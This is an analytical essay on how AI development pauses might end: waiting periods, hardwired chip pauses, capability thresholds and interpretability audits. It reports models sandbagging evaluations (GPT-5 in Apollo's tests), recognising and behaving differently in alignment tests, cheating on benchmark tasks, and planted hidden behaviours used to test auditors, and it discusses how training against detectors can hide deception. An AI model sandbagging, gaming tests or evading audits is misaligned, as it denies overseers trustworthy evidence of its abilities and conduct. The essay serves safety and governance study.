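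Anthropic has adopted a 14-day pause as an experiment and may lengthen it. Tech Trenches notes that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and that the company decides for itself which work counts. The line between exempt work and other work will often be unclear. Improving how well a model follows instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful for research. The exemption still seems sensible, because the new model may help researchers find its faults.

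Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much these measures would delay the arrival of AI that fully automates AI research, and of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | What the estimate assumes | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | It starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement | About 2 months for AI research; about 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |
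| Waiting period of 14 days | It stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for AI research; about 4 weeks for white-collar work |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |

In the last two rows, the 14-day wait slows progress more than a delay three times as long. A developer that postpones one pretraining run does so only once, and can keep improving its methods in the meantime. A waiting period repeats with each new model, and each time it interrupts the process by which models speed up research. These interruptions add up, which is probably why the later milestone is delayed more than the earlier one.

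These figures are medians from wide ranges, and Lifland stresses their uncertainty. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. He also calls it generous to assume that the 60 to 90 days would apply to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, a developer might avoid the wait by improving its model in small steps, so that no version is "significantly" better than the last.

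The estimates measure how much later powerful AI would arrive, not how much safer it would be. Anthropic might improve its security and alignment a lot in six weeks while slowing progress by only a few days. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, because he thinks the world needs many years of slower progress to make the risk very small.

### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". They propose to stop training new frontier models for about ten years by changing which chips the world makes. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus.

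Factories would stop making AI chips that can train new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips would lack some of the operations that training needs, and they could be designed to run only approved models. Some might have a single model's weights built into the circuits. Countries would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. People could keep using AI throughout, which should make a long pause much easier to tolerate.

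The plan relies on how few companies can make the necessary equipment. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Cheating would also be hard to hide. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. A country that wanted to go well beyond Astra would have to divert even more chips and convince everyone that it was using them for something else. The plan also assumes that both the United States and China want to pause as long as each can verify that the other has. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part.

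The technology is not ready either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and gives an estimate of one to four years for them. According to the paper, people could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, so designers would have to make the new ones deliberately bad at training. Until the new chips are ready, governments would need to find and monitor existing ones, and Fithian says the tools for this are still in development.

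Better training methods are a more serious threat to a ten-year pause. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell 3-fold every year, the lowest estimate in *The Closing Window*, then after ten years a developer could do with about two chips what takes 100,000 today, and no inspector could find two chips. Training methods would surely improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments, but they would still improve. Three of the working paper's authors accept this point in Mint, writing that the pause could last a decade or more depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The ten years are therefore more an estimate of how long the pause would remain enforceable than of when AI would be safe.

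After an ordinary pause, a developer can start training the next day with all the chips it has collected. A hardwired pause, which changes the hardware itself, would leave most of the world's chips of little use for training, so developers would have to make new ones first. Training would stay largely on hold for some time even if the treaty lapsed, and governments would have plenty of warning before it resumed.

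This would largely solve the problem of stockpiled chips, but not of stockpiled methods. It would also make the pause slow to reverse if researchers solved the main safety problems in the third year. The authors suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could still use the old kind of chip for declared and transparent work. These could help safety research, but they would also be an obvious place to develop better training methods.

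### When time is the right thing to wait for

A date works well when people already know roughly how long the awaited work takes, as they do with software repairs. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can discover serious flaws in widely used programs. Before release, the developer can run the model on those programs, report the flaws privately, and wait for vendors to write and distribute repairs. Security teams know from long experience roughly how long each step takes, so the developer can choose a date by which most important systems should be safe.

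A date may even work better here than requiring every flaw to be repaired. Security researchers commonly give a vendor 90 days before they publish a flaw, fixed or not. The deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry and keeps one slow company from holding up everyone else.

The staged release of Claude Mythos, which gave defenders a head start of about two months, came closest to this in 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying. Anthropic would still have been unwise to rely on the head start alone, because some organisations never install patches. A later model may also find flaws that Mythos missed, so each substantially better model would need its own delay.

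The same reasoning supports a waiting period that gives testers time to examine a new model. Expert evaluations can take weeks, so 60 to 90 days would allow most of them, while 14 days might allow little more than automated tests.

Nobody has solved alignment before, so there is no record from which to estimate how long the research will take. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align AI far more capable than people, while Amodei is more optimistic about building AI safely without a halt. A pause that ends automatically on a set date would depend on one of these views being right. A review date makes more sense, with the pause continuing by default if the reviewers cannot agree.

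## Ending a pause on a capability threshold

A developer can also make the length of a pause depend on what the model can do. It could then release a harmless model at once and hold back a dangerous one, which seems more sensible than holding both for six months. 80,000 Hours likes such checkpoints because a company that can immediately show its model is safe loses hardly any time, while one whose problem takes years to fix waits for years. But waiting does not make a finished model less capable, so a capability threshold is an awkward way to end a deployment pause, though a natural way to start one.

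### What can change while a model waits

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and suspects that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A policy built on a capability threshold could let the developer release the model in September for three reasons. New tests might show that the model lacks the ability. The developer might have added safeguards strong enough for a model with that ability. Or a rival might already have released a model that can do the same, so holding this one back would prevent little harm.

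Showing that the model lacks the ability can end the pause only if the developer was unsure in March whether the model had it. A model's measured ability usually rises, if it changes at all, as people find better instructions for it and give it better tools. OpenAI moved Astra from possibly Critical to Critical while holding the model back. A developer can retrain a model to remove an ability, but the result is a different model that needs its own tests, and anyone who had stolen the original weights would still have a model with the ability.

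Safeguards can improve a great deal during a pause. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. An ability that is dangerous in one setting can therefore be tolerable in another. So OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers first, and to expand access for defensive work later.

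Defences elsewhere can improve too, as Anthropic hoped when it gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos. Researchers may also develop better tests, but these change only what people know about the model, and the results can be worse than expected.

Safeguards can fail after a pause has ended, so a developer that releases a dangerous model because of its safeguards has to keep checking that they work. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose. The company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but to no higher than "low".

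### How company thresholds work

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, describe an ideal policy in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A company picks one measure of danger, such as how much a model helps beginners with laboratory work, and another of how well its safeguards perform. It decides in advance what level of safeguards each level of danger requires. If the model reaches a level of danger before the safeguards meet the matching requirement, the company pauses until they do. The pause might end when expert attackers, given two weeks, find no reliable way past the filters.

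SaferAI scored twelve AI companies' policies against the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the total scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many wrote of "severe" or "acceptable" risk without giving any way to measure it, and promised to develop safeguards instead of specifying them.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the High and Critical levels, required adequate safeguards before release for models at High. For models at Critical, it also required them during development. Astra's classification therefore affected how OpenAI had to handle the model internally, but it did not forbid release. Thresholds for dangerous abilities also do not cover every reason to hold a model back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because of its conduct.

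Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for help with new ones. Its August Risk Report does not include hacking among the core dangers. Zvi Mowshowitz finds this odd in his review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough. Yet the company's best-known pause, on Claude Mythos, began because of the model's hacking skill.

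Companies can also rewrite thresholds as their models approach them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its policy lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" included in that promise. Anthropic replied that it had changed the system in October 2024 and that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Such changes can be reasonable, because nobody in 2023 knew what later models would be like. But if a company can redefine a threshold shortly before a model reaches it, outsiders cannot rely on the threshold to predict a pause.

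### Anthropic's test for faster research

Anthropic has a further threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

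This question used to be easier to answer, because Anthropic could give its models research tasks, and a model that failed them clearly could not do the work of its staff. Its newest models score so highly on the best of these tests that they no longer distinguish between strong models. The company's case in its February report therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion.

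METR then investigated the pace of research from inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. Its main measure was AECI, the company's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

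Other ways of measuring the speed-up give very different answers. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing for himself, starts from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures in informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

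| What someone measured | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | More code is not the same as more research |
| Employees' own estimates of their productivity | About 12 times | Quick answers to informal polls |
| Output of each researcher (Kwa) | More than 2 times | Assumes that code is as good and as concise as before |
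| Speed-up in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times | Gives only a minimum |
| Speed-up in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Leaves out newer unreleased models |
| Growth in benchmark scores (METR) | 1.9 times | Covers well-specified tasks that are easy to mark |

Individual researchers can become several times more productive while the company speeds up much less, because they still have to wait for experiments and share a limited number of chips. A threshold based on each researcher's output would therefore trigger a pause earlier than one based on the company's progress.

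Even with METR's figure, it is unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the 0.9 increase, AI contributed 0.72. AI's effect is then about 1.7 times the old pace, or about 1.6 times what today's pace would be without that contribution. Both results are below two, but at the top of METR's interval both are above it. The old pace also included some help from AI, so these calculations may understate its effect. Based on the report and Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed the threshold.

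Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stands in relation to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders will struggle to check that report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions by saying the details could show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

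METR's estimate was higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 system card because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. These models matter most for a deployment pause, so a threshold based on tests of public models will show the danger too late.

### When a rival goes ahead

Some policies let a developer relax its safety requirements if a competitor moves first. OpenAI added such a clause in 2025, which applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI committed to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. 80,000 Hours paraphrases the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," which leaves out these conditions.

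Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a list in which the critic Nathan Calvin described this as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. So even if Anthropic has crossed its threshold for faster research, it has not promised to stop.

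The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it wants required of every company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that if safety requires the industry-wide measures, then anything less from Anthropic is insufficient. Anthropic's best reply is that a company that stops alone may reduce the total danger only slightly while losing its influence over other companies. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic therefore estimates both the absolute danger from its models and the marginal danger, which is how much they add to the danger rivals have already created.

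Marginal danger is a reasonable guide for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can download a model that explains how to carry out an attack, withholding an equally good explanation will not protect many people. But a rival's model that has strict filters, or is available only to a few vetted customers, does little to justify releasing another one with weaker protection.

The argument is weak for models that might escape human control, because each model is a separate source of danger. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, deploying both raises the total chance to almost 2 percent, so the second developer adds nearly as much danger as the first.

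SaferAI also warns that companies which measure their risk against one another can lower their standards together. One company relaxes its standards because of a rival, and the rival then cites that company to justify relaxing its own. If a pause ends when a rival catches up, the least careful competitor in effect chooses the end date, and the pause would rarely last more than a few months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and cites Amodei's view that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

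### How to show that a model lacks an ability

A developer that wants to release a model because it falls below a capability threshold has to show that the model lacks the capability. This requires strong elicitation, which means giving the model the tools, instructions and time that would bring out its best performance. Testers also need to make enough attempts, and the model must not be deliberately underperforming.

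Suppose testers give a model the same hacking task many times and it never succeeds. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, its chance of failing n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can be 95 percent confident that p is below the value at which this chance equals 5 percent. For small p, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The true success rate could therefore still be as high as 3 percent after 100 failures, or 0.3 percent after 1,000. The approximation is too high for small samples, but the exact limit is still 26 percent after ten failures and 45 percent after five. An evaluation that takes experts weeks to run may include only five or ten attempts.

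A low success rate may still be too high if an attacker can try many times. An attacker who succeeds 1 percent of the time and can try 300 times has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 1 percent chance, testers must show that each attempt has at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance, which takes about 300,000 test attempts that all fail. This matters more for cyberattacks, which are often easy to repeat, than for a biological weapon that takes months to make.

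The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what an attacker would do. The model might fail 300 times for the same reason if the testers forgot to give it a common piece of hacking software. Those failures would show very little about what it could do with the software. Testers can guard against this by varying the tasks and tools and letting a separate team try to get better results from the model.

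Even with perfect statistics, the upper bound on a model's success rate assumes that the model tries on every attempt. If it tries on only one attempt in ten, 300 failures contain about 30 real attempts, and the bound rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent. If the model always holds back, the failures give no bound.

The concern that a model might underperform on purpose is realistic. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 underperforming in some tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals that testers gave the model strongly affected how deceptive it was, so this does not mean that GPT-5 held back in ordinary tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR had an AI review GPT-5's written reasoning and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI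 to complete a checklist, and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. This was good evidence in 2025, but it required a model that wrote down its reasoning and a developer that answered truthfully.

### Where the measurements run out

Many tests have become too easy for the models that companies most want to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, as 100 percent. This shows that Astra has the skills the test measures, but not how far those skills extend. A developer could start a pause based on such a score, but could not use the test to show that a later model falls below some higher threshold.

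METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes a skilled person, so it has no fixed maximum score. But METR still needs tasks long enough to make the best models fail. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, as METR (2025) noted while building longer ones. In May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and it did not regard its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust.

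Even below that ceiling, the estimates are imprecise. METR estimated that the best public models of early 2026 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If a rule had applied to models above 16 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether it covered these models. The rule would also need to specify a success rate, because the same models managed tasks of only about an hour and a half at 80 percent reliability.

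Cheating adds to the problem. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes illegitimate. Excluding them gives a better measure of honest work, but finding ways to cheat may itself be a skill that matters for safety. A different measure, such as the log-perplexity that OpenAI proposes for its common limits, would avoid some of these problems but would not directly measure any dangerous ability.

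Evaluation awareness affects even well-designed tests. Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, Forkast reports. Earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had said it suspected it was in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, Forkast also reports. A lower figure may mean that a model recognises fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less often. It is hard to tell which is true of Astra, because it writes less when it knows that someone is reading. 80,000 Hours reports that the outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe.

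A model's awareness that it is being tested mainly casts doubt on its failures and good behaviour. A model that breaks into a well-defended system during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. In November, researchers publishing in METR's *Notes* had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because an environment looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model could therefore work hard on capability tests and behave carefully on alignment tests.

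Testers can reduce this problem by using realistic work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did, according to OpenAI's system card for Astra. This is better evidence than results from an obvious honeypot, although OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

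If testers cannot rule out a dangerous ability, a cautious developer should assume that the model has it and end the pause only when the safeguards are good enough. This works fairly well against misuse, because testers can act as attackers and see whether the safeguards stop them. It works less well when the danger comes from the model itself, since the model may behave differently once it recognises the test. Ending the pause safely in that case requires evidence that the model cannot influence by behaving well during tests.

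## What would count as understanding a model

Interpretability could supply this kind of evidence, because researchers would look at the model's computations as well as its behavior. A developer might therefore promise to withhold a model until its researchers understand it, but nobody could check that promise. Researchers who know how a model plans a rhyme could honestly say they understand it to some extent, even if they have no idea whether it would sabotage its successor.

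Researchers have pursued four goals that could give the promise a testable meaning. From weakest to strongest, the goals are to find deliberately planted flaws, detect most real problems in new models, list all the features inside a model, and prove a mathematical limit on the harm a model can do.

### Finding planted flaws

In a planted-flaw test, one team trains a hidden fault into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes such an exercise at Anthropic, in which a "red team" gave a model a fault and several "blue teams" worked out what was wrong, some of them using interpretability tools. The test's great advantage is that the first team knows the right answer and can check what the others find. When auditors find nothing in an ordinary model, they may have missed a flaw or there may be none to find.

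*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger version, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Another is to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour by training a model either on conversations that displayed it or on thousands of invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questions each model, sometimes with a tool for examining its activations, and submits ten guesses. It succeeds if any of them is right.

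Allowing ten guesses is reasonable for comparing tools, which was the benchmark's purpose, but too lenient for deciding whether to end a pause. A company using such a list would have to investigate at least nine wrong guesses for every real flaw. For a stricter test, an outside organisation could plant flaws in some models, include others without flaws, and ask the auditors for a single verdict on each. The developer would state in advance what share of the flaws the auditors must find and how many false alarms they may raise.

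A pass would show that the auditors can catch flaws like the planted ones. If they then found nothing wrong with the withheld model, the developer might reasonably give more of its employees access, with monitors still running. A clean result would be weak grounds for a public release, because the withheld model may have a different kind of flaw.

A developer could also pass by choosing flaws that are easy to find. Across the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, the investigator succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models made with the easiest training recipe and 22.2 percent on those made with the hardest. A developer could more than double its score by changing the recipe, without improving its auditors. It could also let the auditors practise on the flaws that later appear in the test.

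### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and an audit flags 75 percent of flawed models but also 10 percent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed and 900 are sound. The audit misses 25 of the flawed models and clears 810 of the sound ones. So 835 models pass, and 25 of them, or about 3 percent, are flawed.

The audit has cut the chance of a flaw from 10 percent to 3 percent, but 3 percent is still a lot if the flaw could lead to a catastrophe.

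More generally, if a share b of models have a flaw, and the audit detects a share d of flaws and raises false alarms on a share f of sound models, the chance that a model has a flaw after passing the audit is b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]. To get this chance below 0.1 percent in the example, the audit has to detect at least about 99.2 percent of flaws.

| Models with a flaw | Flaws detected | False alarms on sound models | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit | Share of alarms that are false |
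|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 10% | 3.0% | 55% |
| 10% | 99.2% | 10% | 0.1% | 48% |
| 50% | 75% | 10% | 22% | 12% |
| 10% | 75% | 50% | 5.3% | 86% |

Nobody knows what share of frontier models have a serious hidden flaw, and the result depends heavily on it. If half of them do, a model with the same clean audit still has a 22 percent chance of having one. The developers' experience in 2026 suggests that an estimate of one in ten may be too low.

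A false-alarm rate of 10 percent may be optimistic too. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted flaw and reported a hidden flaw in 92 percent of trials. With other instructions to the model, the figure was about half. The auditor most often described a vague aim of keeping users engaged, which fits almost any chatbot. If auditors raise alarms about nearly every model, developers who want to sell their models will soon find reasons to dismiss the alarms.

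Developers could combine several audits. Two audits that each find 75 percent of flaws would together find about 94 percent if their misses were unrelated, and four would find 99.6 percent. But auditors who use the same tools will tend to miss the same flaws, and four audits would also raise at least one false alarm on about a third of sound models.

It also takes a lot of testing to show that an audit is this good. By the same reasoning as for failed hacking attempts, auditors who want 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than 1 percent of flaws must find about 299 planted flaws in a row. If they miss one, they need to test about 473 in total. These must be different flaws, since finding the same flaw in 20 similar models is little evidence that the auditors would find another. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 different flaws.

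### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

All of this assumes that auditors find real flaws as often as planted ones. The way people plant flaws gives good reason to doubt this.

The usual method is to take a finished model and train it a little more on examples that all concern the flaw. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that this changes how the model processes even unrelated text. The researchers ran a model on random web text before and after the extra training, and averaged the difference in its activations over the first few words. A model trained on false facts about baking showed traces of cooking even on this text. When they added the difference back into the activations, the model produced text resembling its training examples. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at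 identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

The researchers suspect that the model overfits to what its training examples have in common. A flaw that emerged gradually during ordinary training, among billions of unrelated documents, might leave no such trace. There would also be no clean earlier version of the model to use for comparison.

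Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the way a quirk is planted in a model affects how easily it can be found. They gave models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters, and made sure each quirk appeared about equally often however it was planted. They then used activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. The oracles led to the right quirk 41.1 percent of the time when it was planted directly, but only 16.3 percent of the time when the model had picked it up by training on another model's answers. Quirks that the researchers worked into a normal stage of training were also hard to find. The models had about a billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, so the exact figures may not carry over.

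The most direct evidence about natural behaviour comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for odd behaviours that nobody had planted in the models, then edited the prompts to find out why they occurred. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The cause was the names of the function's two parameters, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

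The researchers then asked an AI to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Three kinds of interpretability tool that had helped auditors find planted flaws did not help it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted flaw often shows up as an out-of-place concept, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, so it does not stand out. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever showed that one led to the other.

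Some real flaws are easier to find than planted ones, because nobody has trained the model to conceal them. OpenAI, for example, noticed its long-running model's persistence by using the model. But a pause is most valuable for finding flaws that ordinary use does not reveal, and these may resemble the hard cases more than the easy ones. A developer should therefore treat the rate at which it finds planted flaws as a likely upper limit on the rate at which it would find concealed natural ones.

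### Detecting most real problems

A better milestone would concern real problems directly. In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is the closest thing to a dated interpretability milestone from the head of a leading developer. In the longer term, he hoped for a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find many kinds of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching that point within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035.

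Auditors would use their tools to look for signs of deception or hidden aims in a new model's activations, form a hypothesis, and test it by changing the prompt or the activations themselves. Developers would then try to correct any fault and run the tools again. Amodei expected formal tests of this kind to become a key part of deciding when to deploy the most capable models.

He also suggested that democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead in AI to strengthen interpretability before they build truly powerful systems. This comes close to proposing a pause that ends with an interpretability milestone. But he opposed a law requiring such scans at that stage, because it was unclear what companies should have to do.

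The goal is still hard to turn into a test. "Most" could mean 51 percent of problems. Even at 75 percent, a clean audit would leave a 3 percent chance of a flaw in the example above. A single detection rate also treats all problems alike. Suppose a model has 95 harmless quirks and 5 dangerous ones. Tools that detect 90 of the harmless quirks and none of the dangerous ones would find 90 percent of the problems. A useful milestone would set a separate detection rate for each serious kind of problem, such as deception or sabotage.

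The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how many problems a real model has. Developers could check what share of the problems that emerged in older models during use would have shown up in an audit. They could also estimate the total with a method biologists use to count animals. If one team finds 40 problems and a second, independent team finds 30, of which 20 are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 remain. This estimate will be too low if both teams find the same easy problems and miss the same hard ones.

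*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that the US standards agency NIST could start work on common measures of interpretability. But it says that this may be premature, and that ranking companies' efforts is currently difficult. Until such measures exist, each developer will have to write its own test.

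If independent assessors confirmed that audits detect serious, naturally arising problems at a high rate, that would justify much more than success on planted flaws would. A developer could then reasonably release a model to the public after a clean audit, as long as it kept its filters and monitors in place.

The developer could still undermine the test by training against it. Suppose an audit finds signs of deception, and the developer trains the model until the signs disappear. The model may have become honest, or it may now represent deception in a way the tools don't detect, and it would pass the audit either way. To guard against this, assessors could keep some of their tools secret and forbid their use in training.

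### Listing everything inside the model

Even an excellent detector finds only the kinds of problems someone thought to look for, so some researchers have hoped to list everything a model represents.

The basic unit of such a list is a feature, a concept that a model represents internally, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a hesitant tone. Features are hard to list because most don't have their own neuron. Models have far more concepts than neurons, so they store most features as overlapping patterns across many neurons, which is called superposition. This works because only a few features are relevant to any given piece of text, so the patterns seldom interfere with one another.

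Researchers separate the patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. An AI then labels each feature based on the text that activates it. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, according to Amodei, who thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, the list covered at most about 3 percent of them.

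Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains why a complete list of a model's features would be valuable. A behavioural test covers only the situations the testers try. With a complete list, researchers could make claims about the whole model, and perhaps show that it contains no machinery for a given kind of behaviour. The list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought of. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of the field, hopes to support claims such as "a model will never lie", but he calls this a "vague, highly speculative idea".

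Finke turns the idea into a possible condition for loosening an international limit. Developers would have to produce a model above a given level of ability and be able to explain its outputs with an exhaustive set of intelligible features. Finke adds that researchers have not agreed on a precise version of this condition. One possible test would be to replace the model's activations with a reconstruction made only from the listed features and check whether its outputs stay the same. Other people would also have to be able to predict from each feature's label when that feature becomes active.

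Researchers cannot easily tell when such a list is complete. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, whether they can recover a model's features depends on which list they start from, how much error they tolerate and what method they use. The survey found no trained network for which anyone had reported a feature count on these terms. A small average error would not show that the list is complete either. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that language models have information about people who are probably mentioned less than once in a million words or word fragments. A feature that makes a model misbehave in one unusual situation could be just as rare, and leaving it off the list would hardly change the average error.

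A developer could pass the test by accepting a larger error, or by giving features labels so vague that they fit almost any text. It could also list the features of a weak model built to be easy to read. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that researchers can remove superposition from tiny models quite easily, but that doing so in real ones would probably cause a large loss of performance. Finke's version therefore requires the model to have a minimum level of ability.

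And a list of parts doesn't explain how they work together. A model might lie by combining ordinary features in an unusual way, such as those for what the listener believes and what the speaker wants, without using a special feature for lying. Researchers would also have to trace circuits, the chains by which some features activate others. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, too many for people to check by hand. Olah worries that if AI does the checking, people will have to trust one model to trust another.

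If researchers overcame all this, they could end a pause without relying on the model's behaviour in tests, so evaluation awareness would matter much less. A list that covered only familiar situations would not be enough, because the most worrying behaviour may appear in unfamiliar ones.

### Proving a limit on harm

The strongest milestone would be a mathematical proof. Finke takes a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro as representative, and cites a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues for a wider overview. In the 2023 proposal, researchers would first use interpretability tools to extract from the model's weights the algorithms it has learned. They would then state the safety requirements in a formal language and write proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it meets those requirements. The proof might rule out harmful outputs entirely or bound their probability.

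Such a proof would be unusually easy to verify. Finding a proof can take years, but a simple program can check each step. The person who runs the program doesn't have to trust the developer, which could be especially useful between rival countries. People would still have to agree that the formal statement captures what they care about.

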